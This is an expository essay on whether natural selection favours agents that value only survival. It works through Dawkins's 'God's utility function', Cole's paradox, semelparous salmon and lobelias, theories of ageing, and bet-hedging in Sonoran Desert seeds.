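# Does natural selection converge on a utility function that values only survival?

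## The claim that selection favours survival alone

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common in a population because their bearers leave more or fewer descendants than others do. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace announced it in 1858, and it explains why wings, eyes and nesting instincts look designed although nobody designed them. The claim that selection favours survival alone extends this reasoning to values. It holds that selection keeps what survives and discards the rest, so given enough time it should favour agents that value only survival. Love, curiosity, play and the pleasure of music would be leftovers from ancestral conditions, and would last only while competition stays mild. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what selection favours, what it is that survives, and whether any real agent values only survival.

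The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes from 1978: individuals within a species differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in remote generations (differences in reproduction). One of Darwin's examples was a wolf with unusually long legs, which runs faster, catches more prey, avoids starving and has long-legged pups. The conditions are adequate for most purposes, though philosophers have found odd borderline cases, such as two variants that have equally many offspring, where one spreads only because it breeds twice as fast.

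Survival matters to natural selection because a wolf that starves has no more pups. In *The Nature of Natural Selection*, Futuyma (2004) argues that biologists should abolish the slogan "survival of the fittest", largely because selection is a difference in reproductive success, and living to breeding age is only a prerequisite for that. Biologists instead track fitness, a type's expected contribution to later generations. They can measure it over one generation or over the long run, and the two measures agree as long as conditions stay constant.

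### Utility functions and the agents that have them

The claim also relies on the idea of a utility function, which comes from economics and decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the numbers for its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A survival-maximiser is an agent whose utility function depends only on whether a specified thing continues to exist, which may be the agent itself, its genes, or its lineage (a line of ancestors and descendants). If the function assigns 1 to continued existence and 0 to its end, the expected value of an action is the probability that the thing continues to exist.

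An agent that values only survival is stranger than a cautious person. It would refuse a lifetime of music if accepting raised its risk of death by one in a billion, because it gives music no value that could make up for the risk. It might still listen if music had no effect on its survival, since it would then be indifferent. A cautious person gives survival a very large weight but also gives music some weight, and so accepts the small risk of driving to a concert.

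A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps to obtain something else. A survival-maximiser can want food, allies and knowledge instrumentally, so much familiar behaviour is compatible with the claim. The claim is incompatible with non-survival values, which are terminal values whose object is something other than survival, whatever their evolutionary origin. For example, a mother's love for her child may have spread because it helped her ancestors' genes into later generations, but it counts as a non-survival value if she wants the child's happiness for its own sake.

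As-if maximisation is behaviour that an observer can describe as maximising a quantity, such as utility, whether or not the agent represents that quantity. A tree that grows towards the light maximises its sunlight only in this sense. An explicit maximiser represents a goal and chooses its actions by reasoning about that goal, as an investor does when using a spreadsheet to maximise returns.

### The argument and its arithmetic

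With these terms in place, the argument for the claim runs as follows.

1. An agent with a non-survival value will sometimes spend food, time or safety on it.
2. Whatever the agent spends there, it cannot spend on staying alive and leaving descendants. Its type therefore grows more slowly than a type that lacks the value and is alike in every other respect.
3. When two types compete for the same limited space or food, the slower-growing one makes up a smaller and smaller share of the population until it is gone.
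4. The same reasoning applies to every non-survival value in turn, so in the end only agents that value survival alone remain.

Most of the argument's considerable force comes from step 3. If two types start in equal numbers and one grows 1% faster per generation, the ratio between them after n generations is 1.01^n. After 1,000 generations the ratio is about 21,000, and the slower type has shrunk from half of the population to roughly 0.005%. That takes 25,000 years for people, at 25 years per generation, and three weeks for bacteria that divide every half hour. Starting out rare only delays the faster type's takeover. If it begins as one individual in a million, it makes up only about 2% of the population after 1,000 generations, but it passes 99% before generation 2,000. A smaller advantage also only delays the takeover. With an advantage of 0.1%, the ratio takes about 10,000 generations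 instead of 1,000 to grow by a factor of 21,000.

So nobody can defend love or music by pointing out that they are only a slight disadvantage. The multiplication is correct, but its inputs are less certain and can be questioned in three places.

It assumes that the advantage stays the same however common each type becomes. Often it does not. Darwin studied plant species with two forms of flower, adapted for crossing with each other, and used his theory to explain why both forms persist. A simple model shows how selection can hold two variants in place. Suppose that a gene comes in two variants, A and a, with frequencies p and q, and write D, H and R for the one-generation fitness of organisms with two copies of A, one of each, and two copies of a. The frequency of A in the next generation, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, is

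p′ = (Dp² + Hpq) / (Dp² + 2Hpq + Rq²).

If D is the largest of the three and R the smallest, A takes over. If D = 0.9, H = 1 and R = 0.8, the frequencies instead settle at two thirds A and one third a, so a never disappears even though organisms with two copies of it do worst.

Step 2 also has a weak point in the phrase "alike in every other respect", because a terminal value may be what makes an animal do the things that keep it alive. An animal that enjoys ripe fruit for its own sake gets fed because of that enjoyment. Without the enjoyment, something else would have to bring the animal to the fruit, perhaps a calculation about nutrition, which would take time and brain tissue. Step 2 assumes a rival that lacks the terminal value but behaves just as usefully with no extra time or brain tissue, and such a rival is only sometimes possible.

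The biggest problem for the claim is that the calculation compares growth rates. A type whose members never die and never reproduce multiplies by exactly 1 in each generation, so a mortal type that multiplies by 1.01 outgrows it by the same factor of 21,000. If the argument works, selection acts against any type that grows more slowly, including a creature that cares only about its own survival.

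### Three claims in the same words

Someone who says that evolution is "all about survival" may have any of three claims in mind.

The as-if reading is that evolved behaviour looks as though it maximised survival. This is a claim about how observers can describe organisms, so it could be true even of organisms without minds, such as moss. The explicit reading is that selection builds minds that represent survival as a goal and reason their way towards it. This is a psychological claim, and checking it would require studying those minds. The elimination reading is that sufficient competition eventually removes every value other than survival. The numbered argument above is meant to support this forecast, which could turn out true even if no agent alive today maximises survival.

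Evidence for one of these readings is often mistaken for evidence for another. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the closing chapter of his 1966 book, the American biologist George C. Williams observes that a female stickleback normally does well to accept the most active and red-bellied of her suitors, but that she prefers a grotesquely exaggerated model to a male of normal colour and proportions. In her usual surroundings she behaves as if she were maximising the quality of her mate, but she is responding to redness and activity, which can mislead her elsewhere. Williams finds the same pattern in people, whose instinct to choose the sweetest fruit once led them to ripe and nutritious food and now leads many of them to candy. He explains that selection keeps a simple rule where it works as well as a more complex one. This evidence counts in favour of the as-if reading, at least under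 ancestral conditions, but against the explicit one.

### Survival of what?

Anyone who claims that selection favours survival must also specify what survives. In *Foxes in the Show*, a foreword to a new edition of Williams's book, the British biologist Richard Dawkins (2018) repeats Williams's example of Socrates. Socrates the organism died. His genotype, the particular combination of genes he carried, vanished too, because sexual reproduction breaks up such combinations in every generation. Copies of his individual genes may still exist. One can add that his lineage has survived if he has living descendants, though what makes a remote and much-altered descendant part of the same lineage is harder to settle than it looks. His kind, the human species, has survived whether or not he has descendants.

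A trait that helps organisms and their genes survive can endanger the species. Dawkins mentions a hypothetical case in which larger individuals do better within each species, but species of small individuals are less likely to go extinct. Selection within a species would then favour large individuals and their genes, even though they put the species at greater risk. An agent in such a species that set out to maximise "survival" would have to decide whose survival it meant before it could decide how large to grow.

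### The cheetah, the gazelle and DNA

The best-known statement that life has a single utility function is in *God's Utility Function* (Dawkins, 1995), a *Scientific American* article adapted from a chapter of his book *River Out of Eden*. Dawkins uses reverse engineering, in which an engineer assumes that an unfamiliar device had a purpose and asks what problem it would be good at solving. An archaeologist of the future might notice that a slide rule is handy for buttering bread, but a butter knife would not need the sliding middle section or precise logarithmic scales that a tool for rapid multiplication would need.

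Dawkins then pretends that a divine engineer made the animals, and asks what this engineer was trying to maximise. The cheetah's teeth, claws, eyes, leg muscles and brain are what one would expect if the aim had been to kill as many gazelles as possible. But the gazelle is equally good evidence of the opposite aim, the survival of gazelles and the starvation of cheetahs. Dawkins resolves this conflict by answering that the living world maximises "DNA survival". DNA sequences in cheetahs persist by causing cheetahs to catch gazelles, and those in gazelles persist by causing gazelles to escape.

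This is a good explanation of why both animals exist, but it shows less about what either of them values. Dawkins defines a utility function only as "that which is maximized", which requires no agent, no choices and no expected value. The function he finds belongs to the imaginary engineer. A goal inferred from the cheetah's own equipment would be to kill gazelles.

Dawkins is explicit about this in a worked example in the longer book version. In one population of elephant seals, 4% of the males accounted for 88% of the copulations, while the other males still ate a great deal of food. A planner would arrange for fewer males. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, had explained why selection does not. Every child has one father and one mother, so all the males together have exactly as many offspring as all the females together. Suppose that nine males in ten never breed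 and the tenth has ten times the average number of offspring. A mother who has a son can then expect 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 times the average number of grandchildren, the same as she can expect from a daughter. She gains nothing by having only daughters, and the sex ratio stays at half and half. Dawkins writes throughout of the mother's "decision", but warns that this is shorthand. Genes that raise the number of grandchildren become more common, and this doesn't require the seals to know anything about it.

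Dawkins's phrase "survival machine" has probably misled people, because it sounds like a machine whose purpose is to go on existing. In *A Survival Machine*, Dawkins (1996) explains that the organism is a machine for the survival of its genes. Genes cannot catch or eat anything themselves, so they must act through bodies, which they cannot steer from moment to moment. He compares them to beings who want to reach a distant galaxy but cannot travel there, so they beam out instructions for building a computer. Further orders would take millions of years to arrive, so the program has to provide for everything in advance.

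A survival machine, in Dawkins's sense, need not itself live long. A box in his 1995 article tells the story that Henry Ford supposedly sent inspectors round the scrapyards of America to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They reported that the kingpins always had years of life left, and Ford ordered worse kingpins. Dawkins argues that selection works the same way on a gibbon's bones. If one bone never breaks, a mutant that puts less calcium into it can use the calcium to thicken other bones or make more milk for its young. He regards ageing as a consequence of the same balancing, which provides for vigour in the reproductive years but little for later. How far selection will trade an organism's life for offspring varies considerably between species. Dawkins also reports that a student of wrens claimed to have watched one of his wild males sing itself to death. That wren failed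 to prolong its own life, but it may still have been an ordinary survival machine.

A gene can survive only as a sequence that is copied, because the DNA molecules in the wren's cells perished with the wren. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that Dawkins calls genes replicators and the body that houses them a vehicle, a machine that preserves and propagates them. Propagation is the more important of these two functions, so "DNA survival" is much closer to reproduction than to staying in existence. A reader who remembers "survival" but forgets "DNA" will misunderstand the theory.

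The passage in Dawkins most relevant to the elimination reading is about trees. If every tree in a forest were short, each would get as much sunlight as it does now without having to grow a massive trunk. But if one tree grew a little taller, it would overtop its neighbours, and the others would have to follow until all of them were wastefully tall. He compares this to a cocktail party where everyone shouts because an agreement to whisper would last only until somebody broke it. Competition can therefore eliminate something that would have been better for everyone, in this case restraint. But it also produces extravagant traits, including the tall trunks and, elsewhere in the same pages, peacocks' tails and nightingales' songs, which spread because females prefer them. These examples count against the expectation that competition produces lean creatures without a taste for beauty.

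### Better and worse

Williams had made a more basic point three decades earlier, that a gene is selected "on one basis only": how effective it is, on average, at producing individuals who maximise its representation in future generations. Selection therefore favours the better of the alternatives present, whether the population has far more than it needs to persist or far less. ProSocial World's *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* puts this in terms of relative fitness: how well an individual survives and reproduces in absolute terms does not matter, only whether it does so better than others in its vicinity.

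Selection can steadily favour one type while the whole population declines to extinction. Suppose a population starts with half a million individuals of each of two types, and one type multiplies by 0.95 per generation and the other by 0.94. The first type has an advantage of about 1%, much as in the earlier example. After 250 generations its share has risen from half to about 93%, but the expected size of the whole population has fallen to between one and two individuals.

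This is why Williams held that no mechanisms exist for the survival of the species, and why Dawkins lists "Natural selection favours species that resist extinction" among the mistakes students make before they have read Williams. Williams accepted that selection among groups was possible in theory but doubted that it mattered much in practice. He gave the example of a fox that runs repeatedly along its own tracks, which flattens the snow and makes each journey easier but does not make the fox's paws an adaptation for flattening snow. When a species lasts a long time, its persistence is usually a similar by-product, a benefit that selection did not produce for its own sake.

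Step 4 of the argument looks weaker on Williams's account, because it relies on selection removing a creature's wasteful values one by one. Williams holds that a wasteful trait disappears only when a rival without it appears and does better overall. He lists some flaws that persist in the human body, such as the inverted retina and the crossing of the air and food passages, which causes some people to choke to death.

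## Pacific salmon and perennial plants: the price selection puts on an organism's survival

*Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) counts around 5,000 species, or 0.5% of all named animals, that breed in a single bout and then die. This way of life, called semelparity, is much more common among plants. On the simplest reading of the claim, selection favours whatever keeps the organism itself alive, so animals that destroy their own bodies by breeding should be very rare mistakes.

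### Animals that breed once

A sockeye salmon hatches in a stream, grows for several years in the sea, swims back up the river to spawn, and dies a week or two later. *Reproductive Suicide* (Gems, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes how hormones from the maturing gonads raise the output of corticosteroids, the body's stress hormones. These release energy from the fish's own tissues for the journey and for making eggs or sperm, but they also weaken its immune system, much as Cushing's disease does in people. The liver, kidneys, heart and gut all deteriorate. By the end a male sockeye has used up nearly all of his fat and a third of his protein, but exhaustion is not the direct cause of death. The immediate cause is probably disease, according to *Transcriptomic responses to high water temperature in two species of Pacific salmon*, and the level of salts in the blood drops sharply in the last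 few days.

The salmon's body could last much longer. When researchers castrated sockeye before spawning, the surge of corticosteroids did not occur, and the maximum lifespan rose from 4.8 to 8.5 years. Eels normally spawn and die between the ages of 6 and 12, but Gems and colleagues mention two that could not get to the sea to breed. One lived for 55 years in a Danish well, and the other reached 88 in a Swedish aquarium.

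Male antechinuses, mouse-like Australian marsupials, die in much the same way. They mate in one short season, at about 11 months old, and all die within two or three weeks. Testosterone sets off a rise in stress hormones that leads to infections and internal bleeding. The males stop making sperm a month before the season and rely on what they have stored. They copulate for 12 to 14 hours at a time. Males that never find a mate die on the same schedule, but castrated males survive, and males that researchers caught before the season have lived three years or more in cages.

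A salmon that valued only its own survival would never swim upriver, and it would never mature if it could avoid it. It would leave no descendants, so the more interesting comparison is with a salmon that breeds but saves enough energy to recover and breed again. Whether selection favours that salmon depends on how many fewer eggs it produces by saving energy and how likely it is to breed again.

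### How many offspring is survival worth?

The American ecologist LaMont Cole published a calculation in 1954 that seemed to show that survival is worth almost nothing. Suppose that an annual plant produces B offspring and dies, while a perennial produces B′ offspring every year and never dies. Suppose also that every offspring lives to breed the following year. One annual then becomes B plants after a year. One perennial becomes B′ + 1 plants, because the parent is still there. The two types grow equally fast when

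B = B′ + 1.

*Life History Trade-Offs* (2020), a teaching text, compares an annual that has 11 offspring with an immortal perennial that has 10 a year. Ten plants of either type would become about 259 billion in ten years, so immortality adds as much to population growth as one extra offspring a year. An annual with 12 offspring would multiply faster than the perennial.

Cole wrote that the gain from becoming perennial would be "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size" (quoted in Gleeson 1987, *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result*). One more seed should take a plant far fewer resources to make than the roots and stored food it needs to live through a winter, so perennials should hardly exist, yet they are common. This became known as Cole's paradox.

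The trouble is the assumption that every offspring lives. Blomquist (2007), in *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole*, lists it among the shortcuts that Cole took for convenience. Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, removed it. Let c be the probability that an offspring survives its first year, and p the probability that an adult perennial survives from one year to the next. An annual now multiplies by cB each year and a perennial by cB′ + p. Setting these equal gives

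B − B′ = p / c.

Cole's result is the special case in which p and c are both 1. In most species, young organisms die far more often than adults do. If c = 0.01 and p = 0.8, adult survival is worth 0.8 / 0.01 = 80 offspring a year. This resolves the paradox, because producing 80 extra seeds may well take more resources than growing the roots a plant needs to survive the winter.

A perennial with these survival rates and 20 seeds a year multiplies by 0.01 × 20 + 0.8 = 1, so its numbers hold steady. An annual needs 100 seeds to match it. With 101 seeds the annual multiplies by 1.01 a year and eventually replaces the perennial, although the average adult perennial breeds in five seasons and the annual in only one.

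The same calculation shows that when c = 0.01, one percentage point of adult survival adds as much to the perennial's growth rate as one extra seed a year. Suppose a mutation raises the perennial's output from 20 seeds to 25 but lowers its survival from 80% to 76%. The mutant multiplies by 0.25 + 0.76 = 1.01, so it spreads. If survival instead falls by six points, the mutant multiplies by 0.99 and disappears. Selection can therefore raise or lower survival, depending on which mutations arise and how much each changes survival and reproduction. These calculations assume that c and p stay the same from year to year, but in a desert, for example, they vary.

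Blomquist argues that later biologists misread Cole, who regarded life histories as adaptations for the persistence of the group and did not have competing individuals in mind. Cole thought that a species that used too much energy on "unnecessary" reproduction would lose out to other species. But his arithmetic implies that, within a single population, a mutant that has unnecessary offspring spreads. Twelve years after Cole, Williams objected to the idea of adaptations for the survival of the species, and his objection applies here too.

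### Two lobelias on Mount Kenya

Two species of giant lobelia on Mount Kenya let researchers test this kind of model in the wild. Both take an estimated 40 to 60 years to reach flowering size. *Lobelia telekii* grows on dry slopes, puts everything into one flower spike that can exceed three metres, and dies. *Lobelia keniensis* grows in wetter ground, forms a clone of several rosettes, and flowers repeatedly on spikes that rarely exceed one metre. In *Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias*, Young (1990) followed more than a thousand marked plants of each species, most of them for eight years, and counted over 100,000 seeds.

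*Lobelia keniensis* does not flower every year, so the formula needs a small change. Let z be the average number of years between flowerings. A plant then survives from one flowering to the next with probability p^z. Once it has reached its first flowering, it can expect

1 + p^z + p^2z + … = 1 / (1 − p^z)

flowerings in all. If the population is steady, a plant that flowers only once must produce that many times as many seeds to do equally well. At a fairly dry site, adults had a yearly survival of 0.984 and flowered every 13.9 years. This gives p^z ≈ 0.80, so breeding once would pay only if it produced more than five times as many seeds.

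Young estimated how much more seed a plant produces by breeding only once by comparing the two species near the boundary between their habitats. *Lobelia telekii* had three to four times as many seeds per flowering, and its spikes were four to five times as heavy. He took three to five times as the plausible range. At the wetter site the required factor was thirteen, well above that range, so selection should keep the plants flowering repeatedly. At the dry site it was five, the top of the range. At a very dry site within the habitat of *Lobelia telekii*, where a few *Lobelia keniensis* also grew, it was less than three, so selection should favor flowering once and dying. *Lobelia telekii*, which flowers once and dies, does live on the dry slopes.

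The agreement is impressive, but it depends on three populations. The figure for the driest site comes from 30 adults, three of which died in three and a half years. Yearly survival did not differ significantly between the other two sites, and much of the contrast between them comes from how often the plants flowered. Young also could not measure how much *Lobelia telekii* would benefit from surviving flowering, because no adult does. The same problem affects every species that has already evolved to breed once.

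### Salmon and antechinuses die for different reasons

Biologists can partly avoid the problem by comparing related species. The explanation for the lobelias also fits Pacific salmon. Their migration is long and dangerous, so a fish that saved some energy would still have little chance of completing the journey a second time. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that salmon and trout that stay in fresh water and migrate only short distances breed repeatedly and have smaller eggs. Similarly, in a model of 363 populations, breeding only once evolved where the risk of death from other causes was high, or where producing large eggs greatly reduced the mother's survival. Some male hatchery chinook salmon that had not migrated recovered after breeding and spawned a second or even a third time.

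Male antechinuses don't fit this pattern, because females share their nests and home ranges and can live to breed in a second year, so nothing obvious in the environment would kill a male who put less effort into mating. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez think that competition between males explains the deaths. A female mates with several males, whose sperm then compete to fertilise her eggs, and long copulations keep rivals away. Across 52 species of insect-eating marsupials, male survival after mating was lower where testes were larger and copulations longer, both signs of intense sperm competition. Much of this evidence comes from Fisher's own earlier work, but it agrees with the finding that dominant male antechinuses father the most young and die soonest.

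In terms of the formula, the salmon loses little by dying after it spawns, because p would be low whatever it did. The male antechinus might have had a reasonable p, but he gives it up because an all-out effort produces more than p/c extra offspring. He is like the trees in Dawkins's forest, since a male who held back to survive until next year would lose this year's matings to males who did not.

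### Why other animals age

Most animals breed repeatedly and deteriorate slowly, and the main evolutionary theories of ageing rely on the same trade-off. In 1957 Williams proposed that a gene which helps its bearer early in life can spread even if it does harm later. His hypothetical example was a gene that helps bones calcify during growth but calcifies the arteries in old age. The early benefit affects selection more because fewer bearers live long enough to suffer the harm.

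Suppose an animal never ages but has a 20% chance each year of dying from predators or accidents. Only 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, of adults are still alive after 20 years. If they breed at a constant rate, the offspring born after that point make up about 1.2% of all the offspring the original adults produce. In a steady population, selection would therefore favor a mutation that raises yearly offspring by 2% but kills every bearer at year 20, because the 2% gain outweighs the 1.2% loss.

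Thomas Kirkwood proposed the disposable soma theory in 1977. The soma is the body apart from its reproductive cells. Repairing its damaged molecules takes energy that an animal could otherwise use to reproduce. An animal that a predator will probably kill within five years gains very little from repairs that would keep it in perfect condition for fifty. The theory therefore predicts that animals will repair themselves well enough to last their likely lifespan in the wild, and that damage will accumulate after that.

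Gems and colleagues argue that this does not describe salmon, because the fish actively breaks down its tissues and uses the material elsewhere rather than letting them decay for lack of repair. They suspect that milder forms of this process contribute to ageing in people and other species that breed more than once. However, removing the gonads does not always lengthen life. In several studies, castration lengthened the lives of male rats by between 6% and 22%, while removing the ovaries shortened the lives of female rats by about 10%, though not all of these differences were statistically significant.

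Experimenters can test the trade-off more directly by controlling the age at which parents produce the next generation. Michael Rose, and separately Leo Luckinbill and his colleagues, published experiments of this kind on fruit flies in 1984. They started each generation of some lines from eggs laid late in life, and bred other lines from young flies. The late-breeding lines evolved longer lives, and their females laid fewer eggs when young, as Williams's theory predicts. Because the experimenters discarded the early eggs in these lines, a fly had to survive to a later age to have descendants. A fly that outlived all the others but laid no eggs would still have left none, so the experiments did not select for survival alone.

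### Organisms that live for a very long time

Some organisms do look like products of selection for survival. Giant tortoises can live well over a century. Hydras, tiny freshwater relatives of jellyfish, show little or no sign of ageing in the laboratory. Young saw no sign of ageing in *Lobelia keniensis* over eight years either, but that is a short time for a plant that takes decades to flower.

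The same formula accounts for these cases. Survival is worth most when p is high and c is low, meaning that adults are safe and most of the young die. An adult tortoise has a shell that few predators can open, while its hatchlings are small and easy to eat. If only one offspring in a thousand survived, each percentage point of adult survival would be worth ten offspring a year rather than one, though the exact figure would differ because tortoises take many years to mature. Hydras differ slightly because they reproduce mainly by budding from their own bodies, so the tissue they keep in repair also produces their offspring.

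When adults are in constant danger, selection favours reproduction over longer adult life. Fox, in *Perennation and the Persistence of Annual Life Histories*, studied an annual plant, a few of whose members lived beyond their first year. Fox's model suggests that where adult survival is very low, selection generally increases seed production and survival to maturity, and makes living into a second year less common. Charnov (2005), in *Reproductive effort is inversely proportional to average adult life span*, generalises a prediction Williams made about differences between species. In Charnov's theory, a species whose adults live twice as long on average should put half as much effort into reproduction.

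The biologist Richard Alexander, in *Evolution, Social Behavior, and Ethics*, concludes that individuals "clearly have not evolved to survive", and that genes have promoted their own survival partly through effects that make individual lives finite. Selection does lengthen lives when the extra years add more offspring than the organism gives up to live them, so he goes too far if he means that it never does. But selection always favours an earlier death if it brings enough extra offspring, whereas a survival-maximiser would refuse any number. For an immortal organism that breeds every year and whose young survive only one time in a thousand, the break-even number is 1,000. A mutant that died after its first season but produced 1,001 more offspring in that season than an immortal does would replace the immortals. Tortoises live long because they could not lay that many extra eggs.

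## Desert seeds: why maximising individual survival can end a lineage

In the calculations for salmon and lobelias, conditions were much the same every year. In a desert, a plant may produce many seeds after a wet winter and none after a dry one, and its neighbours get the same rain. When all the members of a type do well or badly in the same years, the average number of offspring is a poor predictor of which type will take over.

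### Why the average misleads

Suppose that good and bad years are equally common, and that a type doubles in good years but shrinks to 40% of its size in bad ones. Its average yearly multiplier is (2 + 0.4) / 2 = 1.2. But one good year and one bad year, in either order, multiply it by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it loses a fifth of its members every two years. A rival that multiplies by 1.05 every year will replace it, despite having a lower average.

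Because each year's multiplication applies to whatever the last year left, the right average is the geometric mean. If a type multiplies by W₁ in years of one kind, which occur with probability p₁, by W₂ in years of another kind, and so on, its long-run growth rate is

G = W₁^p₁ × W₂^p₂ × …

For the type above, G = √(2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.89. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, explain that over a long enough period each kind of year occurs roughly in proportion to its probability, so the type with the highest G comes to dominate. If a type's numbers are multiplied by zero in one kind of year, its G is zero, however good the other years are.

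All this depends on the members sharing the same good and bad years. If each member's luck were independent, about half would do well every year and the type would grow steadily by a factor of 1.2 a year. Donaldson Matasci (2008) draws the same distinction in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*: growth depends on the ordinary average when variation is between individuals, but on the geometric mean when it affects the whole population. So selection can act more strongly against a shared risk than an independent one, even when the odds for each individual are identical.

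*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) reviews a dispute about how general this is. In 2013 Robatto and Szentes showed that the difference between shared and independent risk vanishes if time runs continuously and neither birth nor death rates depend on age. Robson and Samuelson replied in 2019 that the difference generally returns when those rates do depend on age. Annual plants are close to the simple model in which the difference is largest.

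Autzen and Okasha caution that the result assumes a large population, and that in a small one chance may determine which type takes over. They add that the type with the higher G may spend a long time close to extinction before it takes over.

### Cohen's seeds

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, applied this reasoning to an annual plant whose seeds can either germinate or stay dormant in the soil for another year. Suppose that half of all years are good and half are bad, and that a seed has no way of telling which is coming. A seed that germinates leaves 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed survives the year with probability 0.9. If a share g of a type's seeds germinates each year, the type multiplies by

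10g + 0.9(1 − g) in a good year, and by 0.9(1 − g) in a bad one.

| Share germinating | Good year | Bad year | Ordinary average | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 45% | 5.0 | 0.49 | 2.75 | 1.57 |
| 90% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 4.59 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A seed that valued only its own survival would never germinate. If it germinates, it becomes a plant that will be dead by the following year whatever the weather, whereas if it stays dormant, it has a 90% chance of surviving the year. But a type of seed that never germinates shrinks by 10% a year, so a million seeds would be down to about one after 130 years.

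A seed that maximised its expected number of offspring would always germinate, since an average of 5 is far better than 0.9. Its type would die out in the first bad year, as Rees (1994) points out for any annual without dormancy whose reproduction sometimes fails completely. This danger is not visible in the ordinary average. The type has one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten years, but if it does, each original seed will have become ten billion, so the average over all possible histories is nearly ten million seeds for each original one. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed more generally that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one.

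Setting the derivative of the long-run growth rate to zero gives g = 8.2 / 18.2, or about 45%. A type that germinates at this rate multiplies about 92-fold over five good years and five bad ones, in any order. Doubling the rate to 90% raises the ordinary average considerably, but the type then shrinks almost as fast as one that never germinates.

Dormant and germinating seeds have the same expected contribution to the next generation, if one counts it as a share of that generation. Dormancy is therefore not a sacrifice for the good of the group, an explanation Williams would have regarded with suspicion. In a good year the 45% type multiplies by 5, so a germinating seed with 10 offspring contributes twice the average. In a bad year it contributes nothing, so its expected contribution equals the average. A dormant seed contributes only 0.9 / 5 = 0.18 times the average in a good year, but 0.9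 / 0.495 ≈ 1.82 times the average in a bad year, when there are few other seeds, so its expected contribution also equals the average. The balance resembles Fisher's account of the sex ratio, in which a mother gains nothing by switching from sons to daughters.

### Annual plants in the Sonoran Desert

Biologists call this strategy bet hedging. An organism accepts fewer offspring on average in return for less variation between years. The best field evidence comes from annual plants near Tucson, Arizona, which germinate in the cooler months and spend the rest of the year as seeds. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks*, a summary from the University of Arizona, draws on 21 years of records from Tumamoc Hill. Reproduction varies between years mainly because of rainfall, which affects some species much more than others. As the theory predicts, the species whose reproduction varies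 most germinate the smallest fraction of their seeds.

A plant with a low germination fraction may be hedging, or its seeds may be waiting for a sign of good weather. Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, call the second strategy predictive germination and distinguish it from bet hedging. *Dormancy and Germination in a Guild of Sonoran Desert Annuals* describes an experiment that helps to separate the two. The experimenters exposed seeds of eight species to different combinations of summer heat and rain, then tried to germinate them at temperatures and day lengths typical of the early, middle and late season. Usually fewer than half of the seeds germinated, and many viable seeds did not respond to any combination. Some seeds therefore do not germinate even when conditions look favourable, as hedging requires.

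Cohen's model is also unrealistic in leaving out competition between seedlings. Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019) included it for ten species in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, using 30 years of data and an earlier model by Gremer and Venable. For each species, they calculated the germination fraction at which a few mutants with any other fraction would fail to spread. These predictions explained 69% of the variation in the observed fractions.

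The yearly survival of dormant seeds ranged from 27% in one species to 83% in another, and it had the strongest effect on germination of the three traits in the regression. Species whose seeds survive better in the soil germinate less, as do species whose seed output rises steeply in wet years. Species that reproduce fairly reliably in dry years germinate more. All three patterns make sense if selection trades growth in good years against losses in bad ones. But the model usually predicted more germination than the researchers observed. Either the plants face some risk that the model omits or they hedge more than they should, and data on ten species from one desert are not enough to tell which.

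### The passengers on the safer ferry

In *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, Kuhle (2015) considers agents that, unlike seeds, choose rationally and aim only to stay alive. He begins with two ferries, one well maintained and one leaking. Everyone who can tell which is safer boards the well-maintained one, while people who can't tell are on both. If the well-maintained ferry sinks and the leaking one happens to stay afloat, everyone who could tell which was safer drowns and some of the others survive.

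In the formal model, each agent chooses between two actions, A and B, in every period. With probability P, which is greater than one half, everyone who chose A survives and everyone who chose B dies. Otherwise the reverse happens. Nobody reproduces, and one agent's choice has no effect on anyone else's chances. Agents differ only in φ, the probability with which they choose A. An agent with φ = 1 always chooses A, which maximises its own probability of survival. The model contains infinitely many agents of each type.

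The maximisers die out because they all choose A in every period, so they all survive or perish together. The probability that any of them is left after t periods is P^t, which approaches zero as t increases. For agents that always choose B, the probability is even lower, at (1 − P)^t. But among agents whose φ lies strictly between 0 and 1, a share φ chooses A and a share 1 − φ chooses B. Whichever action turns out to be fatal, the agents that chose the other one survive, and a fixed share of an infinite population is still infinite. Some agents of each mixed type therefore survive every period with probability one.

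A mixed type can persist even though no individual gains from belonging to it. If P = 0.8, a maximiser has an 11% chance of surviving ten periods. An agent with φ = 0.8 survives each period with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it has only a 2% chance of surviving ten.

Kuhle says this reverses the economists' usual view that competition weeds out irrational agents. He obtains a similar result for investment funds that close when their returns fall too low. Suppose that the market's return and each asset's separate fluctuations both have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that a fund closes if it ends a year at least 20 points below the expected return. A fund that spreads its money over the whole market has a 2.3% chance of closing each year, compared with 7.9% for a fund that picks one asset at random. Each diversified fund is safer, but they all hold the same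 portfolio, so they all close in the same crash. If the market falls 30 points below expectation, about 16% of the single-asset funds survive because their asset beats the market by at least 10 points.

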